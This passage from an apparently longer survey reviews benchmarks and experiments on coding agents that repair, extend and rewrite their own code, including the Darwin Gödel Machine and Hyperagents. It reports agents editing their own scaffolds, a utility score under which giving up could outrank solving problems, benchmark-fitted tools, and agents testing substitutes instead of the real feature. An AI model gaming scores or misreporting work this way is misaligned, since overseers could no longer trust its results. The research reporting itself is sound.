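| Qwen, one passage | 4.1% | 42.4% | 0.4% | 44.0% |
| Qwen, whole file | 1.6% | 9.9% | 1.9% | 6.3% |

Damage was more likely than repair in every case except when Gemini rewrote whole files that had started out faulty. With random variation, all the rates for whole-file edits were much lower, but the damage rate was always higher than the repair rate, though sometimes only slightly.

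Whether a round of blind repair helps also depends on how good the programs are beforehand. If a share c of them is correct, the round repairs (1 − c)α and damages cβ, so it helps only if

c < α / (α + β).

Gemini's whole-file edits had a repair rate of 10.1% for programs that started faulty and a damage rate of 16.5% for those that started correct, so the limit is about 38%. If 80 of 100 programs were correct, one round would repair about 2 and damage about 13, leaving about 69 correct. This estimate is rough because the measured rates are averages over many rounds, but it shows why blind repair becomes riskier as first drafts improve, unless the damage rate also falls.

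Many runs ended in a cycle. One program had to calculate the length of a domain name from two positions, l and k. Gemini changed l − k + 1 to l − k, with a confident explanation of why the original was wrong. In the next round, it changed the expression back, again with a confident explanation. Without a record of its edits, it would have continued this way forever. Some cycles alternated between a correct and a faulty program, so the result would depend on when the system stopped. Cycles were more common and longer when the model edited one passage at a time.

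Wang-Lin and colleagues also tried to control the model's tendency to edit. They compared Qwen's internal activity on programs it confidently classified as faulty with its activity on those it confidently classified as correct. When they shifted the activity towards the second group, the model stopped editing altogether, so it broke no correct programs but also repaired no faulty ones. The adjustment changed how readily the model reported a bug but did not make its reports more accurate.

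The models were small, and even an experienced programmer would struggle to find a fault in a program without knowing the program's purpose. A current agent that had the user's request and could run the code would probably do much better, so these rates should not be applied to it.

### Repair with a failing test

A failing test could show the agent that something is wrong and where to look. Bansal, Jiao and colleagues (2026) separated these two kinds of help in *VIBEPASS*. Their benchmark has 173 faulty model-written programs, each of which passes between 10% and 90% of the official tests for its problem. They evaluated 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

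The models first had to write a test that exposed the fault. They were given the problem description and the program, and were told that the program was faulty. On average, 86% of their tests used a valid input, but only 61% exposed the fault. The main difficulty was choosing an input that triggered the fault, because models that found one nearly always gave the correct output. When they first had to decide whether the program was faulty, the success rate fell to 50%.

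These rates are much higher than the 25% in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, although the models could see the code. The models were mostly stronger and many of the faults were easier, so the two results are hard to compare. The instructions may also have mattered, since a model told that a program is faulty may be less likely to copy the expected result from it.

For the repairs, Bansal and colleagues again told every model that the program was faulty. On average, the models repaired 47.6% of the programs with no test, 45.9% with a supplied test, and 41.6% when they had to write their own test first. Many of these tests were wrong or missed the fault, and such tests made repairs less successful.

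Bansal and colleagues then looked only at cases in which both the supplied test and the model's own test were valid and exposed the fault. The models repaired the fault in 63.9% of these cases without a test, 57.8% with the supplied test and 64.2% with their own. So even a valid failing test gave no clear improvement over knowing only that there was a fault. The researchers suggest that a model's own test is more useful than a supplied one because it fits the way the model is analysing the program.

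Every program in these repair tasks was faulty, so there was no correct code to damage. Even the models without a test had the information that the program was faulty, which was missing from Wang-Lin and colleagues' experiment. Together, the two experiments suggest that a failing test is valuable mainly because it shows whether a program needs editing.

Newer work supports checking repairs as well. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) reviewed 628 studies on improving model-written code. Some methods have a model revise its code in response to warnings from an analyser, a program that looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it. These methods preserved correctness mainly when a revision also had to pass tests or a similar check. Kadam then compared ten methods on the same models. Revision guided by an analyser lowered the share of correct programs by up to 9.9 percentage points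 on one well-known benchmark, despite a check against publicly available tests. On contest problems newer than the models' training data, no method measurably changed correctness.

Kadam also found that, with the same number of model calls, writing several versions and choosing the best usually matched or beat having the model revise its own work. This result concerns maintainability and security more than correctness, but it is still a reason to consider starting again when a repair fails, since a new version cannot get stuck in a cycle of edits.

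### Rules for building a validator

The design rule with the most direct evidence from these experiments is to keep the test writer from seeing the code. Konstantinou and colleagues tested it on five models and three collections of tasks and got the same result throughout, but the programs were short. In a larger project, the test writer has to know the function's name, its arguments and the existing classes it works with. A system could supply this information without showing the function's code, but whether hiding the code would still be an advantage is untested.

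Some of the benefit of seeing the code may be recoverable. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), a study of faults in model-written code, kept the inputs from generated tests and had a model write the expected results from the task description, so that faulty code would not bias the results. In a self-extending system, one agent could read the code to find revealing inputs, and another could decide from the user's request what the results should be. The results on triggering and detection suggest that this would work well, but Konstantinou and colleagues did not try it.

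Writing the tests before the code is the simplest way to hide the code from the test writer, because the code doesn't exist yet. The experiment supports writing tests first only for this reason. It used faulty programs that already existed, so it could not show whether a model writes better code when it has tests to satisfy. SelfEvolve's success rate rose by 20 points with its test-first stage, but that stage also added another check.

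SelfEvolve only partly follows the rule. After a rejection, its test writer receives feedback that may include what the failed function returned, which could influence the tests it writes next. A model that is given both the function and the specification writes the second set of tests, and this was one of the weaker conditions in the experiment. Those tests may still be useful for finding crashes, where the expected result matters less.

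The rule that an agent should edit accepted code only after an outside sign of failure is an inference from two studies. Such a sign could be a crash, a complaint, or a wrong result on an example that the user supplied. Wang-Lin and colleagues measured the damage when there was no such sign, and Bansal and colleagues measured repairs when the models knew about the fault. Neither group compared a system that waits for a sign of failure with one that does not.

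Taherkhani and colleagues found that tests written by the agent itself are often wrong, so failing one is a weaker sign of a bug in the code. An agent that treated every failure as a bug would often edit correct code. Before changing the code, it could ask the user which result is right, as it could when several programs give different results.

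## Benchmarks that follow one program through many changes

Most coding benchmarks grade a program once and then discard it. People keep using a self-extending program, so each new function has to work with code that an agent wrote earlier, without breaking the old functions. Suppose an agent builds an expense tracker that stores each date as free text. The tool for recording expenses passes all its tests, but several requests later, the user wants totals by month and the agent finds "1 Sept", "September 1st" and "01/09" in the same file.

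*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how far scores on single changes overstate success over a whole series. It has 26 programming tasks, each with 5 to 15 rounds of requests. In the continuous version, an agent kept working on its own code, and the tests after each round covered the new request and every earlier one still in force. The first failure ended the attempt, and the remaining rounds counted as failed. In the single-round version, the agent started each round from correct code written by the researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best single-round score of 13 agents, 78.9%, but scored only 44.0% in the continuous version, even though a round counted if any of four attempts passed it. For most agents, the continuous score was 22 to 40 percentage points lower than the single-round score.

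Part of the gap comes from stopping at the first failure. If an agent had an independent 78.9% chance of passing each of nine rounds, a single attempt would pass about 37% of the rounds on average, and the best of four independent attempts would pass about 74%. The actual figure was 44.0%, so probably either the agent's own code made later rounds harder or it failed the same rounds in every attempt. Either way, someone who makes nine requests in a row gets much less than the single-round score suggests.

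### FeatureLoop: adding to an existing project

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, followed agents as they extended existing open-source projects. Their benchmark, FeatureLoop, appeared in October 2026 and has 61 tasks from 34 projects, each with two to eight stages. One task extends Excalidraw, a drawing program that runs in a web browser. The user first asks for a menu for growing a diagram from a selected shape. Later the user asks for the menu to create a second shape joined to the first by an arrow, and then for the arrow to reroute when someone drags either shape. The remaining requests are to convert shapes without losing their text or arrows, add blur effects, and use one shape to clip others.

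A stage is complete only if everything requested so far works and nothing in the original project has broken. Let Qᵢ be the set of requirements stated by stage i. Let Z_g(W) be 1 if the program W passes the tests for requirement g, and 0 otherwise, and let b(W) be 1 if the project's original behaviour survives. Then

Cᵢ(W) = b(W) × (product of Z_g(W) over all g in Qᵢ),

which is 1 for a complete stage and 0 if anything fails. An arrow that reroutes perfectly earns nothing if the menu can no longer create the second shape.

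Separate agents wrote the tests and a reference solution, and neither could see the other's work. The tests for a new requirement had to fail on the reference code from the previous stage and pass on all later reference code. Human reviewers checked every task. These precautions matter because model-written tests often repeat the mistakes in the code they check.

Twelve models attempted every task under three conditions, always in the scaffold Claude Code. In the first, the agent received all the requirements at the start and had one session to meet them. In the second, it received the requirements in stages and responded once per stage. The third added corrections to the staged requirements. Whenever tests failed, another model described up to two of the failures in a plain-language report, for instance that a blur appears on the canvas but not in an exported image. The agent could then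 revise its work, at most twice per stage.

The table shows the share of tasks complete at the end for seven of the models and the average for all twelve models. The last two columns are for the runs with corrections.

| Model | All requirements at the start | In stages | In stages, with corrections | Failed stages repaired | Working requirements kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% | 12.1% | 100% |
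| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5% | 62.3% | 70.5% | 8.5% | 85.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 54.1% | 70.5% | 16.1% | 94.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.6% | 57.4% | 70.5% | 12.1% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37.7% | 57.4% | 70.5% | 24.6% | 83.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9% | 37.7% | 63.9% | 24.7% | 71.7% |
| Hy3 | 21.3% | 32.8% | 36.1% | 13.0% | 81.8% |
| All twelve models | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

GPT-6 Astra completed 44 tasks with corrections and four other models completed 43, so the order at the top could easily be chance.

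Agents in FeatureLoop did worst when they received every requirement at the start, while agents in *SWE-Clar* did best that way. But the *SWE-Clar* agents that started with incomplete requirements often never learned what was missing, whereas FeatureLoop's stages eventually supplied every requirement. FeatureLoop's staged agents also had a separate response for each part of the task. The FeatureLoop result is mildly encouraging for self-extending software, since users tend to ask for one thing at a time.

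The average of 64.1% with corrections depends on a user who notices almost every failure, because the complaints came from the hidden tests. If nobody reviews the code, users will report only the faults they happen to see, and the result may be closer to the 51.6% without corrections. Chance also affected individual results. In 119 cases, a model completed a task when corrections were available but failed it when they were not, yet in 57 of these the successful run received no complaint. In 28 other cases, a model completed the task only when corrections were unavailable.

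### Repairs and regressions

Complaints seldom led to a complete repair. Of 733 stages that failed after the agent's first response, 95 became complete after one correction and another 18 after a second, which gives the 15.4% in the table. This rate understates how often agents fix a new fault, because an unfixed fault makes every later stage fail too and counts again each time. The nine tasks written mainly in TypeScript accounted for 354 of the failed stages, and only 14 of those recovered. In the other tasks, 26% of failed stages recovered.

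When a request contained information that the agent could not have had before, the agent's first response satisfied the request in 77.3% of cases. In about a tenth of these successes, another requirement that the user had already stated was not met.

Feng and colleagues also followed 642 requirements that had passed their tests and were tested again at a later stage. Of these, 73 (11.4%) failed a later check. None of GPT-6 Astra's 57 requirements failed, while 13 of Grok 4.6's 46 did. In one run extending NextChat, a chat application, Grok 4.6 repaired the first stage after a complaint, then introduced a message-handling error while revising the second. It went on to write code for profiles, status and themes without fixing the error, and finished with one of six requirements working.

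Few tasks ultimately failed because of regressions. Feng and colleagues identified the earliest mistake that explained each of the 263 failed runs with corrections, and only 13 of these mistakes were regressions. In 70 runs the new behaviour did not match the request, in 69 the program did not build or run, and in 57 the new code worked but was not connected to the application's actual commands or buttons. Some of the 69 broken programs may also involve regressions, since an edit that stops a program from starting disables everything that worked before.

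In 198 of the failed runs, the agent either did not try the feature as a user would or tested a substitute for it. In one example, an internal merging function passed the agent's test while the live service kept its old behaviour. A validator that tests each new function by itself could miss the same fault when the function must fit into an existing application.

On the nine tasks that every model failed, about a third of the failures came from parts of the program that handled shared information in incompatible ways, compared with 3% on the tasks that only some models failed. The expense tracker would have this kind of fault if one function wrote five columns to expenses.csv and another still expected four. Repairing only one of the functions can leave the mismatch in place.

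### SlopCodeBench: building on the agent's own code

FeatureLoop's agents start from code that people wrote and maintain. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents start with an empty folder and then keep extending their own program. They published the benchmark in March 2026 and later revised it. The revised version has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints, with three to eight per problem. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and the code from the previous checkpoint, but no record of earlier conversations. The specification describes only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the internal structure. The agent never sees the tests or their results.

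One problem is to build a tool that searches source code. The first specification covers only text searches in Python files. Later ones add JavaScript and C++, searches for patterns in the structure of code, automatic fixes, and three more languages. An agent that starts by writing every part of the program to handle only Python will have to rewrite much of it later.

An agent passes a checkpoint only if its program passes all the tests, including those from earlier checkpoints. The table shows this score and two less strict ones for six of the 15 models.

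| Model | All tests | Only tests for the current checkpoint | Only its core tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 62.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% |

Even GPT 5.5 passed only 29 of the 196 checkpoints, and no model passed every checkpoint of any problem. At another 26, GPT 5.5's program fully met the current specification but failed at least one older test. Some of these failures are regressions, and others involve requirements the program never met.

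The core tests check behaviour that the specification states or shows directly. Programs passed them at 64.6% of first checkpoints but only 35.5% of final ones. The drop may come from the agents' deteriorating code, harder specifications at later checkpoints, or both. When an agent crashed partway through a problem, the remaining checkpoints also counted as failures. Separating these causes would require giving some agents clean code at the same checkpoints, as Shen and colleagues did in their single-round version.

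### How Orlanski and colleagues measure decay

Two measures describe the structure of the code, whether or not it works. The measure of erosion starts from cyclomatic complexity, CC, which counts the independent paths through a function. A function without branches has a CC of 1, and each "if" or loop adds roughly 1. Every function f gets a mass that combines its complexity with its number of lines of source code, SLOC:

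mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f).

Erosion is the share of the total mass that sits in complex functions:

erosion = (mass of all functions with CC above 10) / (mass of all functions).

Suppose the expense tracker has three functions. One records expenses (CC 4, 16 lines), one reads the file (CC 6, 25 lines) and one prints a summary (CC 9, 36 lines). Their masses are 4 × 4 = 16, 6 × 5 = 30 and 9 × 6 = 54. No function has a CC above 10, so erosion is 0. The user then asks for foreign currencies, and the agent adds them to the summary function, which grows to a CC of 14 and 64 lines. Its mass is now 14 × 8 = 112, and erosion is

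112 / (16 + 30 + 112) ≈ 0.71.

If the agent had put the currencies in a separate function with a CC of 6, erosion would still be 0. In a small program, one function that crosses the threshold can greatly change the score.

Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or repeated:

verbosity = (lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code) / (all lines).

The researchers wrote 137 rules to find wasteful patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once. Verbosity is the fraction of a program's lines that match a rule, are duplicates, or both. If 50 lines of a 200-line program match a rule, 40 are duplicates, and 10 lines are in both groups, verbosity is (50 + 40 − 10)/200 = 0.40.

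Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. In a problem called forge, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 by the eighth checkpoint, and its cyclomatic complexity (CC) rose from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced a standard tool for reading command-line options with its own code, which handled seven options in nearly identical pairs of branches. It never moved the repeated logic into a shared function.

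For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects, sampling up to 30 commits from each project's history. The agents' code was about twice as eroded as the projects' current code (0.68 against 0.34) and 2.3 times as verbose (0.44 against 0.19). Erosion in the agents' code grew by 0.026 per checkpoint, about five times the projects' 0.005 per sampled commit.

The difference in level is clearer than the difference in speed, because the steps are not equivalent. A checkpoint adds a whole set of requirements, while a commit may change a few lines, and two sampled commits may be months apart with other commits between them. People have also kept maintaining the comparison projects, some of which are very large. The agents wrote small programs, in which one long function has a large effect on the score.

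The cause of the agents' verbosity is uncertain. Kadam points to two features of training that could contribute. Models trained on human preferences earn higher rewards for longer answers, and one common reinforcement learning method lengthens responses, especially incorrect ones. Neither finding comes from a study of code quality.

Erosion barely predicted whether the agent would pass the next checkpoint (a correlation of −0.02). It predicted the cost of the next checkpoint slightly better (0.17), but the number of lines of code was a better predictor of both (−0.21 and 0.50). The results fit Lehman's law of increasing complexity, but they give little support to the idea that this kind of complexity soon makes an agent's changes fail.

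### Attempts to keep the code simple

Orlanski and colleagues tried two prompts to get better code from the agent. One lists bad habits to avoid, such as oversized functions and needless checks. The other contains instructions to plan before writing the code and to tidy it afterwards.

| Model | Prompt | Checkpoints passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | Plain | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
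| GPT 5.5 | Bad habits | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| GPT 5.5 | Plan first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| GPT 5.4 | Plain | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT 5.4 | Bad habits | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT 5.4 | Plan first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Plain | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Bad habits | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Plan first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 |

Both prompts made the code simpler and less repetitive from the start, but it generally still deteriorated at about the same rate. Only GPT 5.4, when given the list of bad habits, produced code that improved between the first and last checkpoints. The prompts raised costs by 12.1% on average and did not raise the share of checkpoints passed for any of these three models. A prompt's effect may also depend on the program. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (2026) compared two software architectures on eleven structural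 measures and found that the size of the effect depended on which one the agent was changing.

Measuring the code while the agent works is much more effective. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested this in November 2026 with four newer models on 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems. After each code change, a tool listed the functions the agent had just edited that had a CC above 6 and asked the agent to simplify them. A control group received the same general instructions without the measurements. In the control group, erosion at the end was 0.70 for GPT-6 Luna, 0.53 for GLM-5.3 Flash, 0.43 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 0.05 for Claude Haiku 5.5, so newer models can still write badly eroded code. With the measurements, erosion was close to zero for all four.

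Much of this improvement came from splitting long functions. When the researchers moved single-use functions back into the code that called them, in both groups, only 8% to 18% of the difference remained for the three models with substantial erosion. Some of the code did become simpler, though, since total branching fell by 14% to 21% for the same models.

The simpler programs were no more correct. When the agents received reports on both complexity and lines their tests had missed, the share of hidden tests they passed at the last checkpoint was 1.7 percentage points lower than in the control group (95% interval for the difference: −3.6 to +0.1). Chapados and colleagues expect simpler code to help in much larger programs, which is plausible but untested. A self-extending system could easily include such a tool, but it would still need tests of behaviour.

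### Why the best scores are 72% and 15%

The best model in FeatureLoop completed 72.1% of the tasks, while the best in SlopCodeBench passed 14.8% of the checkpoints, and no model in SlopCodeBench solved a whole problem. The benchmarks differ in several ways, and no experiment has tested these differences separately, but some results indicate which matter most.

Feedback explains little of the gap. GPT-6 Astra completed 68.9% of FeatureLoop's tasks without any complaints, only about three points less than with them.

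Strictness probably explains much more. SlopCodeBench's hidden tests include many cases that the agent has to infer from the specification, and a program that passes 99 of 100 tests fails the checkpoint. A mistake at an early checkpoint can also make all the later ones fail. Every requirement must work in FeatureLoop too, but its reviewers checked that each test followed from behaviour the user had asked for. If only the core tests count, the best model in SlopCodeBench passes 67.3% of checkpoints, which is close to FeatureLoop's top score. Chapados and colleagues described the scores on SlopCodeBench as near saturation, but they counted the share of hidden tests passed, so their results do not show how many checkpoints the newer models would pass in full.

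FeatureLoop also used newer models than SlopCodeBench, released or updated between July and September 2026. Its agents could follow the structure of an established project and had access to the earlier conversation. In SlopCodeBench, the agent had to build on its own early decisions and infer the reasons for them from the code.

The prototypes build on code that agents wrote, as in SlopCodeBench, and have a user who can complain, as in FeatureLoop. A system limited to self-extension cannot turn an old function into 240 lines of tangled code, but it can still break the function through shared data.

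### Programs that deteriorate while they run

A program can also get worse without anyone changing it, for example by gradually using up a computer's memory. Engineers call this software ageing. In *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications*, Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues (2026) looked for it in four small web services written by language models. The services combined images into an animation, stored credit card details, monitored running processes, and checked whether other services were online. Three AI products wrote the services in JavaScript, Python and Rust, for a total of 12 programs. Every program passed functional tests before it ran for 48 hours under a constant stream of requests.

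Memory use rose significantly in 11 of the 12 cases, by 1.3 to 4.4 megabytes an hour. At the fastest rate, the server would need another gigabyte about every nine days if the growth continued. Response times rose significantly in eight cases, and the number of requests the service could handle fell in seven. Many of these changes were too small for a user to notice, and the largest increase in response time came mainly from a single spike.

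The code contained some plausible causes. Two of the credit card services kept their records in memory with no limit and no way to delete them. The JavaScript image service could leave temporary files behind when a conversion failed, and it ran an outside program without a time limit. But Santos and colleagues could not confirm that these flaws caused the growth. The requests to the credit card services used only a few different values, which may have kept the stored records small. They also measured the memory use of the whole server, so part of the increase may have come from the operating system or other software.

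Memory use in three comparable Python programs written by people grew 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as in the generated Python versions, and two of the three also became slower. The programs were not exact equivalents, so this does not show that models write more durable services. But the study shows that a service can pass functional tests and still not run stably. A service whose memory use grows by 4.4 megabytes an hour would use less than 0.04 megabytes more in the 30 seconds that SelfEvolve allows for a test, far too little for the validator to detect.

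## Experiments with agents that improve their own code

When SelfEvolve adds a function, it leaves its scaffold, the code that interprets requests, writes tests and judges results, unchanged. A coding agent can edit the scaffold too, with the same tools it uses on any other program, and a better scaffold may improve the next edit. Such a change is harder to check than a new function. A validator can test a forecast function on a few cities, but the value of a new agent version depends on tasks that nobody has given it yet.

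### From proof to benchmark scores

The strictest condition for a change is the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires. The machine searches for proofs alongside its ordinary work, and a proof must show that

E[future reward if it makes the rewrite now] > E[future reward if it does not].

The right-hand side includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine has to prove that the change is better than continuing to search, not only that it is better than the present code.

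Nobody can supply such a proof for an agent built on a language model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which may help an agent in one setting and confuse it in another, depending on how the model was trained. Instead of requiring a proof, the paper's system makes the change, runs the new agent on coding tasks and counts how many it solves. Unlike a proof, this score covers only the tasks in the benchmark. Schmidhuber had already used measured results in the 1990s, in a method that Ren and colleagues describe as undoing self-modifications unless they sped up the long-term gain in reward.

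### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The system changes only the scaffold, not the language model. Its first agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing a file or overwriting it completely. The system then runs for 80 rounds and produces one new agent in each.

The system starts each round by picking a parent at random from an archive of every working agent so far. Any agent in the archive can be picked, but those that score well and have few working children are more likely to be. For example, an agent that solves 30% of the tasks and has no children can have a better chance than one that solves 40% and already has several.

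The parent agent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes one new feature. It then receives the proposal as a programming task and implements it in its own code. In one proposal, the parent noted that overwriting whole files risks losing unrelated code, and suggested finer edits. To solve this problem, one agent added edits by line number and by text fragment, with a check that rejects an edit if the file changes too much. Another added a command that replaces a piece of text only if it occurs exactly once in the file, and many later agents descended from this version.

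The system tests each new agent on 10 tasks and, if it does well enough, on 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, an agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two is tested on another 140. Any agent that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. Only 51.3% of new agents qualified. Keeping the weaker ones helped, because two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents.

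The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real problem reports from Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues also ran three restricted versions of the system as controls.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
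| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The most informative version is the one in which the first agent makes every edit, so the improved agents never do the editing. It still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. This suggests that most of the gain came from trying many changes and keeping a record of them, and about 11 points came from the agents becoming better at editing. Three repeats of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gaps on that benchmark are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

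Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the first agent, although it had no earlier exposure to that benchmark. The improvement carried over less consistently when the model was changed. On SWE-bench, the best agent's scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%. On Polyglot, the scaffold that had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini raised the same Claude model's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

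These scores are now out of date. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (November 2026), Ren, Rong and colleagues gave the same kind of simple starting agent a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and it solved 64% of a sample from SWE-bench Verified before changing anything about itself. Self-editing still helped agents that started with high scores. In the same paper, an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 went from 71.7% to 83.3% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, after changing its own scaffold.

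### Always building on the best version

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, also keep an archive, but the agent with the best record so far always makes the next edit. They define "best" by a utility that combines the share of problems solved, p, with the average cost in dollars, c, and the time in seconds, t:

U = 0.5p + 0.25(1 − min(1, c/10)) + 0.25(1 − min(1, t/300)).

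An agent that runs out of time on a problem loses half its utility for that problem. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, the share of problems solved in a sample of 50 from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to a best of 53%. It fell from 44% to 27% in the thirteenth round before reaching 53% in the fourteenth.

The choice of score matters a great deal, because this formula can rank an agent that gives up above one that solves problems. An agent that gives up immediately, at no cost, solves nothing but has a utility of 0.5. One that solves 40% of the problems at $4 and 240 seconds each has a utility of only 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.4. Giving up would not have won in this experiment, because the average results of the experiment's initial agent give a utility of about 0.59, but it could have won if the problems had been harder.

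The agent also built tools that suited the benchmark. One task was to find where a program defines a given name, and in round 9 the agent built a search tool that analyses the structure of Python code. Robeyns and colleagues suggest that it may have exploited the fact that most of their test projects were in Python. The tool is a reasonable improvement for people who work in Python, but it doesn't help with other languages.

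The agent improved little on mathematics and science questions. Its reasoning model, o3-mini, scored 87% and 79% on the two sets of questions when used alone, but the first version of the agent averaged only 76%. The researchers suspect that steps meant to make the agent reason may interrupt a model that already reasons well. A scaffold can make a model perform worse, and an agent that only adds components may not detect this.

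### Making tools and throwing them away

The agent in *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes its own tools but leaves its scaffold unchanged. It starts as a very simple agent that can only run commands, and is told that it may write tools as small scripts. After every step, it is prompted to consider whether a new tool would help. For a problem in a library catalogue, for example, it wrote a script that displays the catalogue's unusual file format in readable form. It also writes its own editing tools, which warn it when the text it wants to replace isn't in the file, whereas the standard command for such edits reports success.

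The agent extends itself only within a single task and then discards its tools, so a faulty tool can spoil only that task's solution. But the agent may write much the same search tool hundreds of times. Xia and colleagues hope to save useful tools for later tasks, which would again let faults accumulate.

With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the agent solved 77.4% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 74.2% for the same simple agent without tool-making. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it solved 75.4%, compared with 70.6%. On a sample of 50 problems, the same Claude model appeared to gain far more, from 62% to 76%. The instructions alone raised its score to only 64%, and adding the message after every step raised it to 76%. The gain of 14 points on 50 problems, compared with about 5 on 500, suggests that small samples can mislead, and the other self-improvement experiments also rely on them.

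Tool-making needs a capable model. The score of GPT-5-Nano, a small model, fell from 44% to 14% because it did not understand the purpose of the tools and often got stuck in a loop.

Xia and colleagues also compare Live-SWE-agent with systems that rewrite themselves. On 60 problems, it solved 65.0%, compared with 50.0% for Robeyns and colleagues' agent and 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The best of the older systems solved 56.7%, or five fewer problems than Live-SWE-agent. Xia and colleagues used the older systems' published scores instead of running them again. The difference in time and cost is clearer, since one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, while Live-SWE-agent needs no preparation.

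### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that turns benchmark logs into a proposal for the next feature, and the agents cannot change it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this limit in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including itself. The language model, the method for choosing parent agents and the evaluation stay fixed in the main experiments.

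The extra freedom brought no clear advantage in coding. On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, while the older system had improved from 14.2% to 30.7%. This makes sense if being good at coding already makes an agent good at editing itself.

The difference appeared in other kinds of work, such as predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The original Darwin Gödel Machine had a median score of 0 on this task, and hyperagents reached 71%. Those numbers exaggerate the change, because the first agent scored 0 only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and tossing a coin would be right half the time. When the researchers rewrote the older system's fixed step by hand for this task, it reached 59%, which was not significantly different statistically from the hyperagents' score. The hyperagents had in effect made a similar improvement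 without a person's help.

To find out whether the meta agents had become better at improving things in general, the researchers measured

improvement@50 = (test score of the best of up to 50 new agents) − (test score of the starting agent).

Researchers took hyperagents that had developed on paper review and a robotics task, froze their meta agents, and used these to improve an agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The original meta agent produced a median improvement of 0 on this task. The transferred meta agents improved the grader substantially, and a further test indicated that nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent. The changes the hyperagents had made to themselves included adding persistent memory and a record of which versions performed well.

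Zhang, Zhao and colleagues state that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. In control runs without the archive, the median score on paper review stayed at 0, which shows how much the system relies on being able to return to earlier versions. A self-extending system that lets an agent edit its own editing procedure would need to keep its old versions for the same reason.

### Thirty-five releases of one scaffold

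People change scaffolds too, and much more often than they release new models. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of such changes in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*. They ran each of 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, twice on the same 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, always with the same copy of the same model. The study isolates the effect of the scaffold, but it is not an experiment on self-editing, because Qwen Code's developers made the changes in their ordinary work.

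The releases solved 30.5% of the problems on average, with no significant trend. The best result, 39%, came from one of the earliest versions, and the worst was 23%. The number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) used per problem rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest ones. The initial instructions grew about 8% longer, and the newer releases took 18% more turns. These two increases multiply because the agent resends the whole conversation to the model at every turn.

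Some of the variation in scores between releases is due to chance. The two runs of a release disagreed on 12.3% of the problems, which implies that its score would vary by about 2.5 percentage points (one standard deviation) across repeated tests. Chance is unlikely to explain the extremes of 23% and 39%, which are too far from the average, but it may be the only cause of a three- or four-point change from one release to the next.

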